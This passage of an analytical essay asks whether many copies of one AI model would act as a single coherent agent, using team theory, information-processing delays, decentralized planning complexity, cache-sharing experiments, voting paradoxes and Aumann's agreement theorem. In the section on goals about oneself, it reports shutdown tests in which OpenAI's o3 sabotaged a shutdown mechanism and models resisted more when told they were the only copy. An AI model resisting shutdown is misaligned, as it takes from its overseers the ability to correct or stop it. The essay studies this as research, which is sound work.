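where E stands for the average over all states. The other terms from the multiplication cancel because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and average zero. None of the added terms can be negative, so every deviation makes the firm worse off, however complicated it is. The team therefore maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function (minus the loss) over all the rules open to it.

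The 1962 article generalized part of this. If the loss is smooth and strictly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), a set of rules that no member can improve by changing only their own rule is the best set for the team. Members of such a team cannot get stuck in a bad convention as long as each keeps looking for improvements.

### Waste without squared losses

In Arrow's example, which does not have this bowl shape, the team's waste is easier to see. Several managers each hold a different resource. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, and each resource can also be used alone for something less valuable.

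In an invented example, one manager has bicycle frames and another has wheel sets. A bicycle is worth $100, and a frame or a wheel set sells for $25 on its own. Each manager receives between 0 and 100 units a day, with every amount equally likely, and must decide how many to send to assembly without knowing how many the other received. Any parts sent to assembly without a match are wasted.

Arrow showed that the best rule sets the same ceiling for every manager. Each sends what they have, up to the ceiling, and sells the rest. Let *p* be the probability that a manager has more than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling by one unit gains $100 if both managers have more than the ceiling, which has probability *p*², so the average gain is $100 × *p*². It costs $25 for each manager who has more than the ceiling, or 2 × $25 × *p* on average. The average gain and cost are equal when *p* is one half,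 so the best ceiling is 50.

If 90 frames and 20 wheel sets arrive, the firm makes 20 bicycles and wastes 30 frames while selling 40 identical frames for $25 each. It therefore treats the same object as worth nothing in one room and $25 in another. If 90 of each arrive, it makes 50 bicycles and sells the remaining parts for $2,000, when it could have made them into bicycles worth $4,000. Over many days, the best rule still earns about $1,040 a day more than selling every part separately, compared with about $1,670 more if the managers had full information.

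This team can also get stuck sending no parts. Neither manager gains by starting alone, since the parts would go to waste. Both would be better off if they adopted Arrow's ceiling together. Shared goals do not guarantee that a group will find its best rule, and Arrow notes that team problems are generally difficult to solve.

### Which kind of coherence the forecasts need

We can judge the shop managers by their rule, which is the whole plan of what each will do for each thing they might learn. No other feasible plan would serve the firm's goal better on average, so the rule is coherent. We can also ask whether one person who knew everything that both managers knew would have set the same prices on a given day. Usually that person would not, so the managers' actions don't look coherent. The two tests agree for a single agent that makes all its decisions with the same information, which is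 probably why people rarely separate them.

The forecast that capable AI systems will pursue one fixed goal in everything they do requires only a coherent decision rule. A team has one, since every member pursues the goal as well as its information allows. Some forecasts also predict that an AI collective will behave like one agent that knows everything its members know. Those forecasts require the collective's actions to look coherent too, and they fail if members have only local information, even when all members share the goal.

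Firms are therefore weaker evidence against the one-goal forecast than they appear. A price gap between two departments shows that no single informed person made both decisions, but the firm might still have one goal. Better evidence would be a manager who could have served the firm better using only what they already knew. In the shop example, an investigator could take the days on which the north wanted a dollar more and check whether some other northern price would have done better on average. A manager who shared the firm's goal and reasoned well would pass this test. One with a personal bonus for high prices would fail it, and so would one who reasoned badly. The test therefore distinguishes local information from conflicting goals and bad reasoning, but it does not distinguish those two from each other.

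A determined defender could also abuse this test, because almost any waste looks excusable if one may assume that somebody lacked a crucial fact, just as almost any behaviour is coherent under some utility function. The investigator therefore has to establish what each member knew. This is very hard in a human firm but easier with AI instances, because their operators can record everything in each instance's context.

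Instances with a common goal could easily fail the test, because team theory calculates the best rule without showing that anyone will find it. When *c* = 1, managers who simply match their own towns lose 1 more than they would under the best separate rule. That rule loses only 1/3 more than a fully informed manager would. An experimenter who compared the managers matching their own towns with a fully informed one would find a gap of 4/3 and might attribute all of it to the division of information, when three quarters of it came from a poor rule.

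### Weak links between the parts

The size of *c* corresponds roughly to near-decomposability, which Simon (1962) described in *The Architecture of Complexity* a decade before Groves and Radner's paper. He explained it with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the temperature is nearly uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days the whole building is at about the same temperature.

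Simon put the rates at which heat flows between cubicles into a matrix. The rates between cubicles in the same room are large, and those between rooms are no larger than some small number ε. He concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is eventually enough. He thought the boundaries between departments work very much like the walls.

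The managers' loss has a similar matrix. Multiplying out the squares gives 1 + *c* for each price on its own and −*c* for the link between the two. The link is about 9% as large as the other entries when *c* = 0.1 and half as large when *c* = 1. Simon's ε measures how fast one part affects another, whereas *c* measures how much one part's best action depends on the other's, but a small value of either means that the parts can work separately for a while without much harm.

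For small *c* the gap is about 2*c*², so it shrinks faster than *c* does. At *c* = 0.1 the managers lose only 0.015 by not talking, and halving *c* cuts the loss to a little over a quarter of that. If an owner can divide the work where the links are weak, a collective should look nearly coherent with hardly any communication. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally were much rarer.

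But weak links can add up in a large group. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, analyzed *n* agents that each have a task of their own and also share a cost that depends on the total of their actions. This might describe many programs that draw on one server. Let *q* be the weight of each agent's own task and γ the weight of the shared cost. Suppose that full information would avoid a certain loss compared with acting on no information at all. If each agent sees only its own situation, the share of that loss that remains is

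γ²(*n* − 1)/((*q* + γ)(*q* + γ(*n* − 1))).

If γ is a tenth of *q*, two agents are left with 0.8% of the loss and a hundred agents with 8.3%. The share never exceeds 9.1% for any number of agents, so weak links do limited damage in this model. But someone who extrapolated from a test of two almost perfectly coordinated instances would underestimate the share for a group of a hundred by a factor of ten.

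### What pooling would have to achieve

People who expect AI copies to escape these limits can reply that the managers' problem is artificial, because two AI instances would tell each other *x*₁ and *x*₂. In theory this is right. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, already counted the choice of what each member observes as part of the central problem of team theory. If observing and communicating required no resources, the best choice would be to give every member all the information, and the team would act as one agent. So the theory doesn't prove that AI collectives must be incoherent, but it does show what their pooling of information would have to accomplish, leaving aside the resources needed to send and read messages.

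The information has to reach everyone whose action depends on it. Suppose, with *c* = 1, that the southern manager tells the northern one *x*₂ but hears nothing back. The best rules are then *a*₁ = *x*₁/2 + *x*₂/3 and *a*₂ = 2*x*₂/3, and the expected loss falls from 1 to 5/6, which is half the reduction that full sharing would achieve. If a head office collected every report but sent nothing back, the departments' own decisions would be as badly coordinated as before.

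Information also has to arrive while it is still true. Moeller and Krishnamachari compared agents that see only their own current situation with agents that all see the whole situation after a delay. They measured the delay against the coherence time, which is how long it takes for an observation to lose about 86% of its value as a predictor. By their formula, in the managers' problem with *c* = 1, fresh local information is better once the complete picture is more than 0.14 coherence times old. If the coherence time is an hour, that is less than nine minutes. With *c* = 10, coordination matters more, and the complete picture is better until it is about 53 minutes old.

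An instance can use both its own fresh information and the old report. Moeller and Krishnamachari don't include this arrangement in their comparison, but they point out that adding information cannot make the best rule worse. When an instance uses both and the two towns change independently, a delay of τ leaves a fraction 1 − e^(−2τ/*T*) of the original gap, where *T* is the coherence time. With a coherence time of an hour, a six-minute delay leaves 18% of the gap and a one-minute delay leaves 3%. This favours AI collectives, which can exchange messages in seconds, as long as the world they act on doesn't also change faster.

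Finally, the members have to recognize which facts matter and use them. This is trivial when each manager has a single number, but apparently harder with real documents. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that teams of language-model agents succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often when the decisive facts were spread among the agents than when one model had them all.

However, a team may not need to pool all its information. Groves and Radner studied a manager who divides a scarce resource among *n* enterprises, each with its own manager who makes a further decision about production. The resource manager announces a price, each enterprise manager replies with the quantity they would want at that price, and then everyone acts. This single exchange was as valuable as having the enterprise managers send the resource manager everything they knew. Complete communication among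 all the managers was better still, but its advantage never exceeded a fixed amount, while the total value of communicating grew at least in proportion to the number of enterprises, so in a large enough team one round of short messages provides nearly all the benefit of complete communication.

This works because the enterprises affect each other only through their total demand, and the average demand of many independent enterprises is easy to predict. Simon described systems of this kind, in which the parts depend on each other only in an aggregate way. Groves and Radner assumed that the enterprises' circumstances were statistically independent and that output was a quadratic function of the decisions. If one event changed every enterprise's needs at once, the average would be harder to predict, and a single round of messages would probably remove less of the loss.

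AI instances that share only a budget or a supply of computing power might coordinate almost perfectly in this way. Coordination is harder for a group writing one large program, because an instance may need to know exactly which file format another has chosen, and it can't learn that from a total or an average.

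## Theory of the cost of reaching a joint decision

An AI instance can ask another which file format it has chosen and get the answer within seconds. Other coordination also requires somebody to read the messages, combine them and work out what everyone should do, while the world keeps changing. This can keep AI instances from pooling what they know before every decision and acting as one agent.

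### How old the data are when the group decides

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many processors it employs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives.

In a simplified version, 1,024 shops report their sales and head office needs the total. A manager can combine two reports into one each round. One manager working alone needs 1,023 rounds. With 512 managers, the first round leaves 512 subtotals, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves a single total, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Hiring more than 512 managers doesn't help, since nobody can add two subtotals before they exist. Any decision that uses every report therefore rests on data at least ten rounds old. The delay grows slowly with the number of shops. A million shops need only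 20 rounds.

An AI instance could combine many more reports at once. If it combined 32 at a time, it would need only two rounds for 1,024 shops. But if reading time is proportional to the number of reports, each round takes 16 times as long as a round with two reports, so the whole job takes as long as 32 two-report rounds instead of ten. Larger contexts shorten the delay only if the instance can read much of the material in parallel.

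Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied firms that have to decide repeatedly while new data keep arriving. One of their examples is a clothing company such as Benetton, which has to match production to the total demand of many outlets. Because processing data takes time, a company that uses recent data about one outlet has to rely on older data about others. Adding layers of managers doesn't always help, they point out, because a manager can't process current data while processing a subordinate's report.

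This bears on AI firms because it limits what a firm can achieve by copying its offices. Van Zandt and Radner show that if data cost money but computation is instant, a firm that doubles in size can copy its forecasting office and have each office do the old job equally well. When computation takes time, somebody has to add the two forecasts, and the data age in the meantime. Large firms don't always do worse, though. They can combine fresh figures from some outlets with older figures from others, and under one set of assumptions in the paper the cost per outlet keeps falling as the firm grows. Van Zandt (1999) finds in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations* that no single number measures the delay in such decisions, because they mix data of different ages.

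When head office sets one production level from old data, the decision is out of date but coherent, because no other decision contradicts it. The firm could respond faster by letting each region decide from its own current figures, but the regional decisions may then conflict. *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* shows that decentralizing can still be better, even without communication costs. In its model, lower offices quickly move resources within small groups, while higher offices move them between groups using older information. Departments A and B could then pay different prices for the same safety improvement until the office above them reallocated resources. Van Zandt finds in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* that decentralizing decisions allows larger hierarchies, although accumulated delay and administrative costs still limit their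 size. A well-run AI firm might therefore accept some incoherence in order to act on current information.

### Faster processors in a faster environment

AI instances can make each round much shorter. The benefit depends on the coherence time, which is how long an observation remains a good guide to the present. If ten rounds take an hour and the coherence time is ten hours, the delay is a tenth of the coherence time. With that delay, when each shop manager also had an old report from the other, about 18% of the loss that instant pooling would remove still remained.

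If processors become a hundred times faster, the ten rounds take 36 seconds. If the market changes no faster than before, only 0.2% of the loss remains. But if the competitors' AI systems also change their prices a hundred times as often, the coherence time falls from ten hours to six minutes. The delay is again a tenth of the coherence time, so 18% of the loss remains.

Van Zandt and Radner made this point about information technology in general, reasoning that faster technology should allow larger firms but also makes each firm's competitors move faster. They called the argument heuristic and did not derive it from their model. The data they cite are ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked information technology to smaller firms in 1994. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in 1998 that firms with more demand for the technology also decentralized more decisions, perhaps because firms in fast-changing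 markets do both.

The argument also applies only to the parts of the world that speed up along with AI. Competitors' prices, or files that other agents are editing, can change as fast as AI acts, but steel plants and people's tastes presumably can't. An AI collective should coordinate very well about things that change slowly and have the most trouble keeping up with other AI systems, including its own members.

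### How hard it is to find the best joint plan

A team with time to spare still has to find a good set of decision rules. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding one is NP-hard for two members who share a goal and choose once from a finite list of actions. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

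Suppose two members each see one of 20 signals and pick one of two actions. An agent that saw both signals could treat each of the 400 combinations separately and compare four pairs of actions for each, for 1,600 evaluations in total. A member who sees only one signal needs an action that works across all the signals the partner may have seen. The partner's action depends on the partner's own rule, which has to suit all 20 of the first member's signals. Each member has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rules for choosing an action based on the signal. A computer can easily find the best reply to any one rule, so it can try all million. With 100 signals there are about 10³⁰ rules to try, while the agent that sees both signals needs only 40,000 evaluations.

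The two shop managers could solve their problem with a few lines of algebra because their loss was bowl-shaped. The NP-hardness result means no such shortcut is likely to work for every team.

Plans with several steps are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies two agents with a common reward and separate observations. Finding their best plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It has been proved that no polynomial-time method solves every case of such a problem. A single agent that sees the whole state of the world can plan in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the state, planning is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier than NEXP-complete, though nobody has proved it.

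Planning is harder for two agents than for one because a lone agent can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities about the world. An agent with a partner must also consider what the partner has seen and how the partner will interpret it, so its plan may need a separate instruction for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a five-step plan covers 31 histories, so each agent has 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. A sixth step multiplies that number by more than four billion.

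People who expect AI collectives to be coherent can rightly point out that these results describe the worst case. Many real problems are easier because their parts are only weakly linked or because they have some other helpful structure. The results also concern finding the best possible plan, and a group with a decent plan may pursue its goal consistently enough. A group of people facing the same problem would also have less computing power. But more computing power helps little with the hard cases, since a computer a billion times as fast could not search six steps exhaustively in the time the original took to search five.

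Communication is a better remedy. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) shows that a team's decision problem is no harder than a single agent's if the agents share all their observations at every step. This assumes that sending and reading messages uses no resources, and that every agent has taken in the messages before the next action.

### Agreement when messages may fail

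Unreliable channels are a further obstacle. Suppose two instances have to switch to a new file format at the same moment, or their program will crash. The first sends "switch at noon" over a network that sometimes loses messages. The second replies that it received the message, but doesn't know whether its reply arrived. A confirmation of the reply would have the same problem.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analysed this as a failure to reach common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a scheme never lets one instance switch alone, and consider the case in which both switch after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender will switch even if the message is lost. The other instance must then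 switch too, so both would switch after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. The scheme can therefore only have the instances switch without any message being delivered, or never.

This rules out certainty, but not very high reliability. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, three copies of an instruction will all fail to arrive about once in a million attempts. Halpern and Moses also described weaker kinds of shared knowledge that real systems can reach, such as everyone knowing a fact within a fixed time of each other. That is enough for most business decisions. Shared weights might also help two instances settle on the same convention before they exchange any messages.

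### Passing internal states instead of text

Shared weights should help most with exchanging information. Patel and Imas and colleagues expect copies to pass on what they know almost without loss, and researchers have begun to build systems that attempt this. Most of these systems send the key-value cache, which holds numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it reads and writes, and uses to produce the next token. The receiver can then continue roughly as if it had read the sender's context. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such methods, Yingzhuo Liu (2026) points out that copies of one model need no translation because they represent information identically. Liu estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has room for more than 40,000, though not all of that capacity necessarily holds useful information.

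In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to translate one model's cache for another and blend the two caches. In one pairing, this network was about four-fifths the size of the receiving model. On four question-answering benchmarks, the method was about 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than exchanging text, and 2.5 times as fast on average. Most of the tests used small models with different weights. Average accuracy was 48.0% for a pair of different models, 46.4% for a model paired with itself, and 41.5% for that model fine-tuned alone. The exchange was slightly less useful when the weights were identical, presumably because a different model extracts different information from a question.

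Both models in that experiment had read the same question, so neither held private information. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, argue that the method is unsuitable for agents because it requires identical contexts. Their own method works across different contexts by sending a summary of what the receiver lacks, and they report that it was 8.5 times as fast as text in early results. But a summary can omit information, even when it consists of internal states rather than text.

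Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested copies of the same model. In the chain arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and each receives the previous agent's whole cache. Their system, LatentMAS, was on average more accurate than groups that exchanged text, by 2.8% in the chain and 4.6% in a hierarchy of specialists. It also ran at least four times as fast. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the sender's output directly.

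But better benchmark scores don't show that the agents were using each other's thoughts. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. On two standard benchmarks with three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and on a third with one size, any benefit of the right cache over a wrong one was smaller than 2.8 points, a figure taken from LatentMAS's reported gain. On one medical benchmark, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Apparently the receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache, almost regardless of which question it came from.

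Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The receiver could not otherwise know these pairs, but had to say which name went with a given word. With the sender's cache, one Qwen3 model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, compared with 23–25% when the sender had read irrelevant pairs. So the caches can carry private information between copies, and they help when the receiver needs that information.

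The transfer sometimes lost information, even between copies. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the receiver got 84–86% right from the cache, but at least 499 of 500 when the researchers put the facts into its prompt as text. Cheng and colleagues included the text condition only to check that the model could do the task, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two media, but it does show that text can carry a few short facts reliably. The same test detected no transfer of private facts through the Cache-to-Cache translator.

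### The cost of reading

Caches are also large. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and stores about 74,000 numbers for every token, so the cache for 10,000 tokens is about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for the text. At a gigabyte per second, sending it takes a second and a half. According to Liu's survey, sending a cache is worthwhile only if it saves more reading and writing time than it takes to set up the transfer and to send, adapt and insert the cache. Developers are therefore looking for ways to send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, describes a system that transmits the cache of a single layer.

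Sending a cache saves the receiver from processing the original text, but the cache still takes up room in the receiver's context. In LatentMAS, each agent's memory includes everything its predecessor passed on. This is manageable with four agents and a short question, but not with hundreds of agents and long documents.

The number of possible exchanges grows faster than the group. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs. If every agent writes a 500-token update and reads everybody else's, each reads about 600,000 tokens and the group reads 719 million. A shared forum reduces the writing, because each agent posts its update once instead of sending 1,199 copies, but it doesn't reduce the reading.

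Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) claims that an agent uses about as many resources to pass on context as to act on it, whereas people may hold long meetings before they start work. If so, briefing another agent to do a task uses about twice the resources of doing it directly. The paper gives no measurement for this, and the ratio must vary a lot, since a one-line instruction can start hours of work.

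Liu's survey estimates that reading a message takes about as much computation as writing it, but reading is faster because a model can read many tokens in parallel and has to write them one at a time. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests with very small models, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens, while the receiver read 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds. AI instances can therefore read each other's messages very quickly, but when every instance reads everything, each message still uses computation and takes up space in every instance's context.

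Copying avoids much of this cost when one agent informs many. An owner can duplicate an instance together with its context, so a thousand copies can start with all the information the original had. Copying doesn't help with pooling, which combines information from many contexts into one.

A large group can instead pool its information through a tree of summaries. If 1,200 agents repeatedly merge their 500-token updates in pairs, keeping each summary to 500 tokens, and everyone reads the final one, the group reads about 1.8 million tokens instead of 719 million. However, the final summary takes 11 rounds to prepare and leaves out nearly everything. Liu's survey warns that this kind of pooling may suppress evidence held by a minority. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a fact that only one agent reported, the fact has only a 57% chance of surviving all 11 rounds.

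## Theory of what shared weights make common: goals, votes and roles

Team theory assumes that all members want the same thing. Identical weights only partly ensure this in AI collectives, although people who expect such collectives to be coherent usually rely on them to do so. An instance's goals depend on its context as well as its weights, and two instances with exactly the same goal can still compete.

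### Goals in the weights and goals in the context

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an AI agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of training reward, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the environment. The training data and rewards shape the weights, so their effects are common to all copies. The rest reaches an instance through its context and can differ from copy to copy. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* points out that people use "the same AI" loosely, to mean either that two systems have the same weights or that their prompts and contexts look alike.

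Arbel and colleagues find it hard to predict whether two instances of one model would cooperate if one were told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be fairly content if some flight gets booked, or each might fight for its own destination.

Suppose two instances of a model are told to book different flights for a traveller who can afford only one ticket. If training has given both the goal of getting her where she wants to go, their instructions are evidence about her wishes. The instances then disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by comparing messages. If the Copenhagen request came an hour later, both should book Copenhagen. But if each instance treats its own instruction as the goal, comparing messages won't help, because each can understand the other's instruction perfectly and still want to book a different flight. The instances have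 identical weights in both cases, so we can't tell from identical weights whether they share a goal.

The instances themselves may not know whether their goals match. Arbel and colleagues expect an instance in this position to be cautious. If the Istanbul instance controls the money, it might let the other one only look up car services to the airport until it has learned what the other wants. The pair would then spend resources on restrictions and monitoring, as a firm whose members have divergent interests does, even if their goals matched.

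### Goals about oneself

An indexical goal is one that an agent counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, a goal that a friend's climb would not satisfy. An AI system trained to be helpful might similarly want to be the one that helps the user, rather than want the user to get help from any source.

Copying an indexical goal does not produce a common goal. Two instances may both have the goal "my task succeeds", but "my task" refers to a different task in each. If there is only enough computing power for one task, they have as much reason to compete as two strangers would.

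| Where the goal comes from | Goal about the world | Goal about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Users get accurate answers": copies agree | "I give the accurate answer": copies may compete |
| Context | "The traveller gets to Istanbul": copies agree if they have the same instruction | "My booking succeeds": copies may compete even with the same instruction |

Identical weights therefore guarantee common interests only in the top left cell, and only if no instruction overrides the goal found there.

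Ordinary training may not determine whether a model learns the goal "the user gets help" or the goal "I help the user." In a typical training episode, one instance answers one user and is rewarded if the answer helps. Both goals lead to the same reward every time because no other instance is there to help the user instead. Training several copies on one task and rewarding them for the joint result could separate the two goals, since a copy that took work from a better-placed copy would lower the reward.

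Arbel and colleagues infer from shutdown tests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. In these tests, run by the AI safety organization Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer hosted the only copy of them and that they would never run again. This is weak evidence, because being told that it would never run again might make a model resist more even if it cared nothing about copies.

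### Votes between people who want the same thing

Even if all the instances have the same goal about the world, they still have to turn many opinions into one decision, and voting is an obvious way to do it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voting has a serious problem when members want different things.

Take three managers choosing between safety projects X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each manager is consistent, but the majority goes round in a circle. Arrow's theorem covers every rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

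- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always prevails.

The theorem has no bite when all the rankings are identical, because majority voting simply returns the ranking that everyone already has.

However, a common goal makes instances rank *outcomes* identically, whereas they usually vote on *actions*. If their evidence about what each action will do differs, the circle can return. Suppose three instances all want to avert as many accidents as possible, and each estimates from its own files how many each project would avert:

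| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Instance 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Instance 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These instances rank the options as the three managers did, so pairwise votes again produce a cycle. But the instances all measure success in accidents averted, so they can average their estimates and choose X. The managers can't do this because they have no common unit for comparing one manager's bonus with another's embarrassment. Shared goals remove Arrow's problem if the instances exchange estimates, but not necessarily if they only exchange votes.

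### Votes about facts

A group can also contradict itself about facts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) studies groups that must judge several connected questions, such as a court that should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

The same thing could happen to three instances deciding whether to replace a valve. Let *p* be "the valve is worn" and *q* be "a worn valve would leak". The valve needs replacing only if both are true. The instances have read different inspection reports and judge as follows:

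| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | yes | no | no |
| Instance 2 | no | yes | no |
| Instance 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority vote can accept *p*, accept *q* and reject "*p* and *q*" even when each instance's judgments are logically consistent. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, doesn't depend on goals, so it can arise among copies whose goals are identical.

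The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on *p* and *q* and deducing the rest. It would then replace the valve, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group deduced its decision from the votes on the conditions, it would make the sacrifice anyway.

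List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), they compared this theorem with Arrow's and found that neither is a trivial consequence of the other. So avoiding Arrow's theorem through shared goals does not avoid this one.

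Contradictions are probably harder to notice when a group votes on different days. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well refuse. An AI collective could contradict itself in the same way if different instances handled the three decisions, each with only part of the record in its context.

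The dilemma disappears when opinions meet a condition that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. The condition holds if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side and all those who say no stand on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose answers are consistent. Copies that differ only in how cautious they are might line up this way, but copies that have read different files often won't. No order works for the three instances in the valve table.

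It also helps if instances give probabilities, because much of the trouble comes from forcing them to answer yes or no. Suppose the instances' probabilities for *p* are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for *q* 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and for both together 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.33. One person could consistently hold all three beliefs, and the group can use the 0.33 to decide whether a new valve is worth the money. Averaging is still a poor substitute for reading the reports. If instance 2's report on the valve is five years out of date, the others could tell it so, and the average for *p* would rise well above 0.63.

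### When copies should agree

Perhaps copies that start with the same beliefs can talk until they agree. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with the same prior (their probabilities before either receives private information). It proves that if their posteriors (their probabilities afterwards) for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

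Common knowledge is a strong condition. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can treat as four possible causes of a server crash. Causes 1 and 4 require a technician, and the true cause is 1. The east instance's log narrows the cause to 1 or 2, so that instance assigns a probability of 1/2 to needing a technician. The west instance's log rules out only cause 4, so that instance assigns a probability of 1/3.

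Each can work out the other's probability. East knows that West would assign 1/3 under cause 1 or 2. West knows that East's log always narrows the causes to 1 and 2 or to 3 and 4, and either pair gives 1/2. They know each other's probabilities and still disagree, because West can't be sure that East knows West's probability. If the cause were 3, East couldn't rule out 4, and under cause 4 West would be certain that a technician was needed.

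Now suppose they talk. West announces 1/3, so both know that the cause isn't 4. East announces that its number is still 1/2. If the cause were 3, East would now know that and announce zero, so West can rule out 3 and move to 1/2 as well. Aumann's result implies that such exchanges continue until the numbers match.

Copies of one model seem unusually well placed to meet these conditions, since identical weights are the closest thing to a common prior that any group of agents is likely to have. But Aumann noted that even people who respect each other may suspect systematic biases in each other's reasoning. A model whose answer changes with the order in which it reads the same facts has such a bias. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies further assumptions in Aumann's proof. The agents must commonly know which prior they share, that each of them updates it by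 the standard rule of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. An AI instance can easily violate the last assumption by reading a file that contains an error.

Agents may agree perfectly without sharing the information they need. Suppose East and West have each chosen file format A or B by tossing a fair coin, and want to know whether their formats match. Whatever its own format, each gives a match a probability of 1/2. They announce this to each other and it becomes common knowledge, but neither learns anything about the other's format. Half the time the formats will differ and their program will crash. If each had sent the letter of its format instead of its probability, both would have known whether the formats matched. Agreement in Aumann's sense therefore removes contradictory beliefs from a collective, but not necessarily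 the problems that arise when only some members have the relevant information.

### Copies that get in each other's way

Sameness also creates a difficulty that ordinary firms rarely have. Suppose *n* identical instances receive the same list of *n* equally important tasks, and each must choose one without communicating. If their reasoning is deterministic, they all pick the same task. They do better by choosing at random. Of the *nⁿ* ways they can choose, *n*! cover every task, so the chance of full coverage is *n*!/*nⁿ*.

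| Instances and tasks | Chance that every task gets done | Average number of tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 9% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 6.5 |

Favouring some tasks over others would only lower the chance of covering them all. Every instance has the right goal and all the facts about the tasks, and lacks only a way to tell itself apart from the others.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, analysed this kind of problem with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both taxis must follow the same strategy and each independently chooses the home group with probability *p*, the average payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1.5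 when *p* = 1/2.

Neither taxi can improve on this alone. If one tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does. Emmons and colleagues proved that this holds for any team whose interchangeable members share a payoff and a strategy. If no small change to the shared strategy helps, no change by a single member helps either, however large. To see why, suppose one member could gain by switching to some action, and let all the members shift a tiny probability ε towards it. The chance that exactly one of them switches is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The shift would therefore help the team, so the shared strategy could not have been the best one nearby.

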